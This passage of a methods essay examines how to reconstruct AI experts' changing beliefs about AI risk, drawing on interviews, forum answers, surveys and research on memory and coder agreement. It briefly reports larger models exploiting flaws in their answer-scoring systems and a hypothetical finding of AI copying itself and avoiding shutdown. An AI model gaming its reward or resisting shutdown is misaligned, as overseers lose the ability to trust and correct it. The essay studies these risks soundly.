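| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Any of these | 46% |

The total is close to the 50 percent from the podcast, but takeover makes up less than half of it. He expected most people to die in half of the takeovers, which gives an 11 percent chance of that outcome. Adding the 9 percent from war, terrorism and similar causes gives a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. His "probability of doom" in April 2023 was therefore 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on the question.

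The 22 percent also has two parts. He gave a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by people would take over, and a 7 percent chance that a later generation, built by AI, would do so. Replying to a reader, he guessed that the 15 percent would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. He evidently expected people's actual efforts to remove about 70 percent of that risk. He also thought it quite unclear how hard the alignment problem was. These details give a coder far more information about his view of alignment than most warnings provide.

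It still doesn't show that his view had changed, because each figure gives his estimate at only one time. Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog and podcast, listed him at 10 to 20 percent in March, which a coder might use as an earlier baseline. But that figure and the 50 percent he gave in April are probably estimates of different outcomes, rather than evidence that he became much more pessimistic in a month. The March list doesn't define the outcome, but 10 to 20 percent fits his 15 percent for takeover by human-built AI and is close to his 20 percent for most people dying.

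Christiano's figures also move without new evidence. He wrote that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Readers also can't infer a change in his timeline from the numbers, which mostly describe what happens after people build powerful AI. He could have moved his estimate of its arrival from 2060 to 2030 and left the numbers nearly the same.

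### A collapse of belief and an old argument

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many people into AI research, gave no percentages, but his record shows two changes clearly. In mid-2023 he spoke to the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, about watching his core beliefs collapse. He said he thought about AI practically every day and that it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time.

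He used to think AI would take hundreds of years to become even remotely like a human mind. Now he was torn between five years, 20 years, and having no idea.

Hofstadter was just as explicit about the limit he had expected AI to reach. He had pictured computers approaching the level of the human mind "but from beneath", without overtaking it. By 2023 he thought AI might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. His account is clearer than Hinton's remark that he had "suddenly switched" his views, because Hofstadter said where he had thought the limit was.

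The reason he gave explains both changes. Signals in the networks behind chatbots travel in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a simple design. This made him suspect the human mind is less complex than he believed when he wrote his books. If so, engineers need less time to match it, and there is less reason to expect machines to stop at its level.

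The changes are harder to date. Hofstadter told Kim that some systems had given him pause perhaps 20 years earlier, and he mentioned the chess computer Deep Blue, the programs that beat the best Go players, and machine translation. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified," according to a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his. In public he went on criticising language models energetically, so a coder who knew only his published articles would date the fear about nine years too late.

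He said very little about alignment or misuse. He called it conceivable that AI systems would destroy humanity, but he didn't explain why they might. He was distressed that machines would soon "eclipse" people, which could happen even if nobody meant any harm and every system did what its developers intended. He thought that handing over to such successors might be all right if it took hundreds of years. The Decoder (2023) quoted another of his worries that also involves neither misuse nor loss of control: that people will treat chatbots as reliable authorities and so undermine the very idea of truth.

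Stuart Russell's record shows almost no dramatic change. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told the senators that his research "over the last decade" had been about how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than them. That dates his concern with control to about 2013. A coder doesn't have to rely on Russell's memory, because he published a book on the subject in 2019 and explained the coffee-fetching robot example to LeCun and Bengio the same year.

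Russell had long believed that AI would eventually surpass people and that controlling it was a serious unsolved problem, so both beliefs are recorded as "already held", which is a stronger finding than "unknown". He could still have come to think the problem was harder, or to expect AI to surpass people sooner, since believing it would happen eventually doesn't imply a date. His prominence in 2023 isn't evidence of either change, because he had been making the argument for years and ChatGPT had given him a much larger audience.

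### Someone who was asked what had changed

The fullest set of changes comes from a person who isn't famous. On an online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, someone asked others how their beliefs about AI had changed in 2023. The question named timelines, the likelihood of various risks, and plans for alignment. One participant answered under separate headings, and the changes went in different directions:

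- Timelines: long ones seemed less likely.
- Misuse: more worried about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and manipulation, because experimental results suggested that AI would soon make them a real problem.
- Alignment: much more optimistic about one part of it, training an AI to behave reasonably in normal situations, because ChatGPT mostly did. The main remaining worry was whether an AI would accept correction when circumstances changed.
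- Politics: far more optimistic, because the public and governments had begun to take the subject seriously.

This participant's probability of doom fell overall. In the terms of Bengio's poll, PA and probably PB rose, but greater hope about alignment and politics outweighed those increases. An interviewer who asked only "Are you more worried than a year ago?" would have heard "no" and missed all four changes.

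Another participant said their estimate had fallen from about 30 percent to about 25 percent, and also credited governments' reaction to GPT-4 for the change. Their timeline hadn't changed. For the next five years they were less worried about misalignment and more worried about misuse, because language models didn't seem to pursue goals of their own unless people set them up to do so.

The optimism about alignment may not have lasted, and a coder who read only the first answer would have missed the later doubts. In a later reply, someone who appears to be the first participant writes that this part of alignment looks harder than they had thought. They quote a former DeepMind employee who had found that larger models are better at exploiting flaws in the system that scores their answers, so developers have to keep collecting new human ratings.

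These are anonymous or little-known people recalling a year, with no earlier statements to check their answers against. Their answers are good evidence of what they thought had changed, but can't substitute for the views of better-known experts.

### What made the difference

The table gives the verdict for each person that the evidence above best supports. "Level only" means the record shows what the person believed in 2023 but not whether that belief was new.

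| | Timeline | Capability ceiling | Alignment difficulty | Ease of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Probably unchanged | Unknown | Perhaps easier; weak hint | Unknown |
| Amodei | Probably unchanged | Unknown | Level only: solvable | Probably easier |
| Hofstadter | Much sooner, over many years | Higher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Russell | Unknown | Already held | Already held; any change in degree unknown | Unknown |
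| Christiano | Unknown | Unknown | Level only: quite unclear | Unknown |
| First forum participant | Sooner | Unknown | Partly easier, later doubted | More worried; probably easier |

How alarmed a statement sounded had little to do with how much a coder could recover from it. Altman's "lights out" was the most quotable phrase of the six, but it identified no changed belief. Hofstadter's despair would have been just as uninformative if he hadn't also said what he used to expect, and about which question. Giving a reason also helped, since Hofstadter's surprise at one-way networks and Amodei's biology study each point to a particular belief.

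Numerical estimates were useful for tracking change only when the person defined the outcome. Amodei's percentages can't be divided between misuse and loss of control. Christiano defined his outcomes, so each of his estimates can be compared with any later one that uses the same definitions. But he had no earlier set, so his record, though the most precise of the six, doesn't show whether his assessment changed.

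What can be recovered depends most on what each person was asked. Altman's audience asked about the best and worst futures, and Axios asked Amodei for one probability. In the forum thread, people were asked what had changed and reminded that the answer might differ between beliefs. Any journalist could have asked the other five the same question in about a minute in 2023.

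## How far can public statements and later recollections be trusted?

An expert may give a clear but wrong answer when a journalist asks what changed. The expert may have adjusted the answer to suit the audience. Sincere experts can also be mistaken, because people misremember their old opinions and don't always know what changed them.

### Do people mean what they say in public?

Political scientists who study leaders through their speeches have two rival hypotheses. Under the consistency hypothesis, people express the same beliefs to every audience, so a speech is a fair guide to what the speaker thinks. Under the impression management hypothesis, people choose their words to achieve something, so the beliefs they express vary with the audience and occasion. Most people probably do some of each, but how much is hard to determine because researchers need a record of what the same person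 said when they thought the public would never hear it.

Saddam Hussein left such a record. In January 1981, after some confusing telephone calls with his generals, he ordered that all calls be recorded, and American forces found thousands of recordings after they invaded Iraq in 2003. Two political scientists compared 58,000 words of his private talk with 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews on international affairs. They used a computer program to score both sets on four measures: how hostile other countries' actions sounded, how hostile his own sounded, how much control he seemed to think he had over events, and how complex his thinking was. The scores for hostility and control were based on his verbs. The complexity score compared his use of words such as "possibility" and "approximately" with his use of words such as "absolutely" and "certainly".

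The researchers made 16 comparisons between his public and private statements, scoring everything he said and then separately what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel. In 13 of them, both scores were on the same side of the average for 110 world leaders. Anyone who took his hostile speeches at face value would have been mostly right about his outlook. Two of the three mismatches were in complexity, where he scored higher in private. The gap was widest, at two standard deviations, when he spoke about the United States.

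Thirteen out of 16 is a lenient count, though. Saddam's descriptions of Iraq's own conduct towards the United States count as a match because they were more hostile than average in both settings, but they were over three standard deviations more hostile in private. In private he was also talking to subordinates, and may have been performing for them too.

One comparison of John F. Kennedy's public and private statements supports inferring private beliefs from public speech, but another, of the Cuban missile crisis, found signs that he was at first more belligerent in private. *Bill Clinton's operational code* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2000) compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that spontaneous remarks are the better source, particularly for identifying a person's own predispositions.

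These studies measured general outlook, so they are limited evidence about AI researchers. Someone could privately put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, tell a reporter 20 percent, and use equally gloomy verbs both times. But if scientists' statements also become less complex in public, separate beliefs would blur together. A researcher might tell a colleague, "I think criminals could do real damage with this in a couple of years, and I'm much less sure about losing control." On television that could become "This is extremely dangerous." She would be sincere both times, but a coder could learn little from the second remark except that she was worried.

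The preference for spontaneous remarks also needs some adjustment, because a prepared text is often the better source for a forecast, even if it is a worse one for the speaker's mood. Hinton's spontaneous conversation at the Royal Society in 2015 shows his general outlook well, but he spent only two sentences on control. Bengio's carefully prepared Senate testimony contains definitions and ranges of dates that he would probably have skipped in conversation.

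Someone can also manage an impression without being insincere, as Hinton did when he chose a figure of 10 percent to convey seriousness.

### Remembering an old forecast

An expert who says "I used to think it was decades away" is reporting from memory, and knowing how things turned out can distort such memories. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and in most versions it was false.

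Fischhoff found that students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. This was true in all 24 comparisons, and the difference averaged 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know.

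Unlike those experiments, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts, which is closer to the situation of an expert in an interview. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten.

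About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. Based on the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers, a student who had given such an event 20 percent would remember giving it about 61 percent. The opposite error, remembering too low a probability for events that hadn't happened, was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

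The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. Two failed, while the third, with 890 participants, replicated the second experiment and found a medium-sized effect.

If the hindsight effect is real, it should make experts understate how surprised they were. By 2023, chatbots could pass exams and explain jokes, and researchers would tend to remember having half expected this. An expert who says "I used to think it was decades away" is admitting surprise despite this effect, and may once have expected human-level AI even later than they now recall. However, the effect on memories of such forecasts is indirect, because human-level AI had not arrived.

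Another theory of memory allows for errors in the opposite direction. On this theory, people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their present one and judging whether they are likely to have changed. People who assume that such opinions are stable will remember an old view much like their present one, while those who believe that an experience transformed them may remember a bigger change than really occurred. This could easily happen to a scientist who has become famous for changing his mind.

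There are hints of this in Hinton's and Bengio's records. Hinton recalled ignoring the existential threat, and Bengio recalled looking the other way about misuse. Both seem to remember being less concerned than their earlier remarks suggest. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and both recollections have other explanations.

A coder therefore can't correct for memory errors by adjusting every recollection in the same direction. The 2015 record suggests that any error in Hinton's remembered forecast was small, but Bengio's old forecast can't be checked as precisely.

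People can also misremember their past views in ways that favour the side they have taken. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from the past?*, describe a German study in which people said in 2020 how risky they found COVID-19 and were asked at the end of 2022 to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how worried they had been, and unvaccinated people tended to underestimate it. The errors were larger among people who saw their vaccination status as an important part of who they were.

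The same could happen on both sides of the argument about AI. A researcher who now belongs to a group that warns about AI might remember worrying earlier than she did, and one who has spent years calling the fears absurd might forget that he once found one of them plausible. Sprengholz and colleagues also report that the bias shrank when people could earn a significant sum for remembering correctly, so it wasn't just forgetfulness. Interviewers seldom pay experts for accuracy, but they could read out an old quotation before asking experts what they used to think.

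### Explaining a change of mind

An expert's explanation of what changed their mind is harder to get right, because it is a claim about a cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, people often give a plausible theory of why someone would judge that way.

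*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a well-known experiment in which shoppers took part in a supposed consumer survey. They chose between four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Position strongly influenced their choices, and they favoured the pair furthest to the right. But they didn't mention position when they explained their choices.

On this view, an expert asked in 2023 what had changed their mind would name a respectable, well-known cause, most obviously ChatGPT. They might leave out a friend's anxiety, the number of colleagues who had begun to worry, or a month of reporters' questions, perhaps without noticing their effect.

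Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the processes people supposedly couldn't report, and there is now good evidence that people can report some of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is perfect agreement.

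The participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy. A coder is also an outside observer and has usually seen much less, so it is risky for a coder to reject an expert's explanation merely because another sounds more likely.

But the participants in this experiment had an easier task than an expert in an interview. They had just made the same kind of choice 100 times, and the researchers gave them a list of the factors. An expert explains a single change, often months later, and has to think of the possible causes without help. In older tests, people who described their thoughts only after finishing a task forgot or invented a substantial part of them.

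A stated reason can be useful even if it wasn't the real cause. Hinton said he was impressed that copies of a model can pool what they learn. Even if a conversation he has forgotten actually changed his mind, the argument about copies suggests that the belief that changed was about how capable AI can become. A coder can therefore use the reason to identify the belief while remaining unsure what caused the change. Dates help with the cause by ruling out events that happened after the change.

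### Incentives on both sides

People who warned about AI and people who dismissed the warnings both had reasons to exaggerate. A researcher who works for an AI company may want to play down dangers that could bring regulation. Yann LeCun, who rejected the fears, worked for Meta. Hinton shared the fears but worked for Google until the spring of 2023, and he admitted that employees censor themselves to some extent. Warnings can also serve a company's interests, because a chief executive who calls AI dangerous implies that the company's product is powerful, and might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

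Advocates also have financial reasons to exaggerate or play down the risk. A charity that works to prevent AI catastrophes can raise more money when people are frightened, and a trade group that opposes regulation can raise more when companies think those fears are unjustified and likely to lead to bad laws.

The effect of reputation on what experts say is harder to predict. A scientist who warns about extinction may gain a large audience but lose the respect of colleagues who consider the idea science fiction. Publicly changing position would embarrass both someone who has mocked the idea for ten years and a famous convert to it.

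People who have an incentive to say something may still believe it. The incentive weakens their statement as evidence of belief only if it makes people more likely to say such things without believing them. Suppose a company's research director says the risk is small, and a coder initially gives even odds that she believes this. The coder estimates a 0.8 chance that she would say it if she believed it and a 0.4 chance if she didn't. Her statement then raises the probability that she believes it from 50 to 67 percent. The same estimates would give the same result for the head of a charity who says the risk is large.

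A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose the research director instead says that the risk is large, and that she would have a 30 percent chance of saying so if she believed it and a 2 percent chance if she didn't. If we initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that she believed it, her statement raises that to 94 percent. The head of a charity who announces that the danger is smaller than he thought deserves the same credit. These numbers are invented, but a coder who uses different numbers for the two sides should be able to explain why.

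The timing of an incentive also matters. LeCun already worked for Facebook, as Meta was then called, when he made much the same argument in 2019. His job could have influenced him both times, but it can't explain a change. When an incentive and an opinion change together, it is much harder to tell whether either caused the other. Hinton's departure from Google raises this problem for his statements in the spring of 2023, and Bengio's launch of LawZero raises it for his growing optimism since 2025.

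### The case for later clarifications

Memory and incentives both give a coder reason to doubt later explanations, but ignoring them entirely would be too strict because the original quotations have problems too.

Editors choose which words to print, and the speaker may be the first to notice that a story is wrong. Hinton took only hours to correct the impression a newspaper gave of why he had left Google, and Bengio objected to a BBC headline. A coder who excluded all clarifications would have to accept the news outlet's version in both cases.

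People also use clarifications to answer questions nobody had asked them, as Christiano did when he gave separate probabilities and Schneier did when he explained why he signed the extinction statement. Both were explaining recent statements, so they didn't need to remember anything from long ago, and they knew things about those statements that no reader did.

A clarification about the past can also be checked against dated records, if they exist. For example, Bengio's 2023 FAQ shows that he was partly wrong when he later recalled having had no idea how to fix the problem.

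### When to let a clarification override a quotation

A coder should not use the same standard to decide whether to accept "I never said that", "I meant something else", "I used to believe something else" and "I have changed my mind since", because these are different claims.

1. If the person disputes the words, look for a recording or a full transcript. Without one, a prompt denial should outweigh a headline or a paraphrase. Against a direct quotation, it only makes the wording doubtful, so the coder should avoid relying on the disputed words.
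2. If the person explains what they meant, accept the explanation when the original words allow it. Suppose Ines Falk, the fictional researcher, said in April that terrorists could use AI to design a virus, and explained in May that this was an example and that losing control worried her more. Both statements can be true. If she had said in April that terrorists worried her *most*, the May statement would conflict with it, and the coder should consider whether she had changed her mind.
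3. If the person describes an earlier belief, a dated statement on the same question should outweigh the memory. If there is no such statement, use the memory, label it as recalled, and lower the confidence.
4. If the person says what caused a change, use the explanation to help identify which belief changed. Before accepting the cause, check that it came before the change.
5. If the person reports a new belief, add it with its own date and leave the old entry alone. Bengio's confidence in 2026 that he knows how to build safe AI doesn't alter what he believed in 2023.
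6. Give more weight to a clarification that came soon after the original statement, and to one that goes against the person's interests. An explanation years later that happens to suit a new employer or a new cause needs support from something else.
7. Change only the claim that the clarification addresses. Hinton's correction about Google, for example, left his forecast as it was.

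## How can a reconstruction be checked?

Nobody can compare the conclusion that Hinton already thought AI would be hard to control with what he really believed in 2015, but there are other ways to catch a bad reconstruction. A second coder may read the same statements differently. The person may say something that would be unlikely, or spend years on work that would make little sense, if the reconstruction were right. An interviewer can also ask the person about each belief.

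### A second coder

Two coders apply the same written rules to the same statements without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the result depends on who coded the statements.

The percentage of answers that match is a poor measure, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with two observers and ten items. Suppose the items are ten sentences by Vera Holm, and the coders mark whether each reports a change in her view of alignment.

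| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second coder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The two coders disagreed on four of the ten sentences, a rate of 0.4. They gave 6 yeses and 14 noes in total, so two answers drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Although the coders agreed on 60 percent of the sentences, their agreement was barely better than chance.

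Social scientists usually rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw tentative conclusions down to 0.667, and discard anything lower. A reconstruction fails this check if alpha for a belief is below 0.667. The coders should then rewrite their rules and try again on fresh statements, or give no verdict on that belief.

Experts rarely say explicitly that they changed their minds, which makes the raw percentage of agreement especially misleading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently coded texts from 14 political science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, but alpha was below 0.45. Clearer rules can help a lot. Alpha for one study rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers wrote fuller definitions and guidance for mixed cases.

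Agreement between two coders doesn't prove that they are right, because both can make the same mistake, such as taking "bad actors" as a sign of a new fear of misuse.

### Language models as coders

A language model can serve as a cheap extra coder. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their rules to 13 models. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed better, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. These models were therefore about as good as the humans, though the humans had no training in the particular tasks.

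The models and the human coders had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, the models matched one human coder 89 percent of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66 percent of the time when they didn't.

Higher scores usually come from easier material. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), the best cheap models reached 97 to 99 percent agreement on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. But Haman kept only posts that three leading models had all labelled the same way, which removed most of the borderline cases. Even so, one small model got only 4 percent of the hardest sarcastic posts right. A model like that might code Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world as a forecast.

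*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports that two people agreed 86 percent of the time on whether real news sentences about the war in Ukraine took a side. One of them agreed with a model only 73 percent of the time.

Implied attitudes are even harder to code. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found both human and machine coding of evaluative language too unreliable to train other software on, and cited earlier work in which coders agreed least when the writer only implied an attitude. The researchers also couldn't tell which words had led a coder to a label, and they recommend having coders mark them. This would be just as useful for a sentence that mentions both criminals and loss of control.

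In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several models to break down guests' arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95 percent of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Timeline beliefs should therefore be easier to code than beliefs about alignment difficulty, which are largely causal claims.

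The models filled gaps in each speaker's argument on the assumption that it was coherent, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. But a premise that would complete Holm's argument is not necessarily one she holds. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led them to an opinion. They also compared different speakers, whereas studying a change of mind would require comparing one speaker's arguments from two dates.

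None of these studies tested whether a model can detect that a belief changed. A model's training data probably includes a lot about Hinton's later warnings, so it could interpret an ambiguous sentence from 2015 in light of them. Removing his name may not help if the model can still identify the quotation.

A safer use of models is to find the statements that need a careful human reader. In the better-coded studies, Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with each other roughly three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on other texts. For texts that stay ambiguous, they propose reporting a range. If 6 of Holm's 20 statements are clearly about misuse and 4 more might be, the share is between 30 and 50 percent.

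### Statements held back

A colleague can set aside some of a person's statements before the coder begins. The coder reconstructs the person's beliefs from the rest, then writes down how likely the hidden statements are to contain various answers.

Hinton's interviews would have suited this check well. Suppose two coders had read the newspaper reports of early May 2023 but not the PBS transcript. One decides that misuse was his main concern, and gives a 30 percent chance that he would call AI taking control the main danger on PBS. The other gives 80 percent. He did call it the main danger. Squaring the error, a common way to score such predictions, gives the first coder 0.49 and the second 0.04. Always guessing 50 percent would score 0.25, so a reconstruction fails if it averages 0.25 or more over a dozen or so predictions.

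Rival reconstructions must lead to different predictions about the hidden statements. Correctly predicting that an expert will repeat a well-known line doesn't show which reconstruction is better. Old statements are particularly useful because they can be used to check what people say about their own past. For example, Hinton's recollection of ignoring the existential threat can be checked against the 2015 New Yorker profile.

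Later statements are less suitable for checking a reconstruction, since the person may have changed their mind again. For example, someone reading Bengio in 2023 could not have been expected to predict his optimism in 2026.

### Later work and money

A reconstruction can be checked against an expert's later career choices, since changing careers is much harder than telling a reporter that one is worried. If a reconstruction concludes that Ines Falk came to think misuse was easier and alignment no harder, we would expect her to turn to biosecurity or computer security before alignment research. The coder should record this prediction in advance, with a deadline. If three years later she has founded an alignment laboratory and given nothing to biosecurity, the reconstruction has failed, unless she had some other reason for her choice, such as lacking the skills for biosecurity.

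A match between a reconstruction and an expert's later work is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because different beliefs can lead to the same work. Bengio's decision to found LawZero is consistent with believing that alignment is hard, that he can solve it, or that there is little time.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to how large someone thinks a risk is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes a forecaster who thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Someone with this view could raise their estimate 25-fold and still support the same policies.

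### What separate questions recover

A questionnaire can ask about each belief separately, whereas an interviewer usually lets the speaker choose which danger to discuss. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In an interview, people in either group might just have said they weren't worried.

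The answers tended to cluster, so a person's view on one statement was a clue to their view on others. Field also found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Some experts who never mention this argument for loss of control may not know it.

Even these statements sometimes combined two beliefs. A person who expects AGI in 2060 could agree or disagree that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about", depending on how long they think people need to prepare.

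The study by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute separated beliefs more thoroughly. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups were nearly 90 percent sure that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A reporter who heard only the second pair of answers might have wrongly thought the sceptics didn't expect powerful AI this century.

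The institute also asked about causes, so readers can compare misuse with loss of control instead of guessing, as newspaper readers had to in 2023. The concerned group's median was 12 percent for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, 3 percent for AI causing it by accident, and 0.5 percent for people using AI to cause it.

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. For each event, they estimated its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. One of the best was a finding by METR (which tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this finding would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while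 those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power.

The same evidence could even push people in opposite directions. Five concerned participants said the METR finding would raise their estimate, but one said it would lower theirs from 60 to 3 percent, which nobody could have inferred from the initial estimate. This participant reasoned that an AI willing to demonstrate such abilities to its testers was probably aligned.

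### Why group surveys can't settle it

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey. It drew answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, 15 percent of those contacted, and was about four times the size of the 2022 survey. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047, 13 years sooner. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

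In both years, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, so the wording must have affected the answers. Different people answered the two versions, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

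Wording changed the dates even more. People asked for the year by which the chance of automating all tasks would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by certain years gave answers that implied 34 years. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. Wording doesn't fully explain the shift since 2022, because even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the earlier combined forecast. But anyone who compares a person's answers to two differently worded questions could easily mistake a 17-year difference caused by wording for a change in that person's view.

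Researchers as a group may have shortened their timelines in 2023 without becoming more afraid, but this need not be true of any individual researcher. Suppose three people put the risk at 1, 5 and 20 percent, and a year later the same three, in the same order, put it at 5, 20 and 1 percent. The median is 5 percent both times, even though all three have changed their minds. If different people answer each year, the median can also move when nobody has changed their mind.

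*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers went back to people from a 2016 survey, their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Comparing separate groups had made opinion look stable, because new respondents in 2019 gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2058 that a different group had given for a similar question in 2016.

### Asking the same people again

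Rosenberg and colleagues recorded each participant's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the reasons for it, at the start and end of the eight weeks when Hinton and Bengio were giving their interviews. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. None of its members raised their estimate and six lowered it, three of them because the public or governments had begun to take the danger seriously. One member went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to the possibility that AI takes over without wiping people out, so this person may not have thought a takeover was any less likely.

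One sceptic raised their estimate partly because Hinton and other developers saw a risk. Another doubled theirs because most participants' estimates were higher, and a third had made a typing error.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel over three years, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert's answer rose by 0.2 of a level. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than one level.

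These are real individual changes, but the answers don't show whether an expert's timeline shortened or their expected capability ceiling rose. Another question in the same survey separated whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists from when they would. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting what will happen, though. Someone can be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose a scenario without believing that the scenario has a 25 percent chance of happening. The institute revised an early report after critics pointed out that it had confused the two kinds of prediction.

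### A short questionnaire

Asking an expert directly can also show that a reconstruction is wrong, if their answers contradict it. But if two wordings of a question produce answers that differ by more than the supposed change, the check is inconclusive.

The interviewer should ask each question below about today and about a fixed earlier date, such as January 2022, and ask what caused any difference. The interviewer can show experts old quotations to help them remember, but only after they have given a first answer. Asking the same questions again a year later would measure change without relying on memory.

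An expert's answers should also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2045, and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens, can't put the overall risk at 10 percent, because those two answers already imply 15 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts this way and dropped 13 as incoherent or implausible.

The conditional questions matter most because they hold other expectations fixed. For example, the alignment question specifies 50 years, so an expert's shorter timeline isn't mistaken for a new view of the problem.

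| Belief | Question | Conditional question |
|---|---|---|
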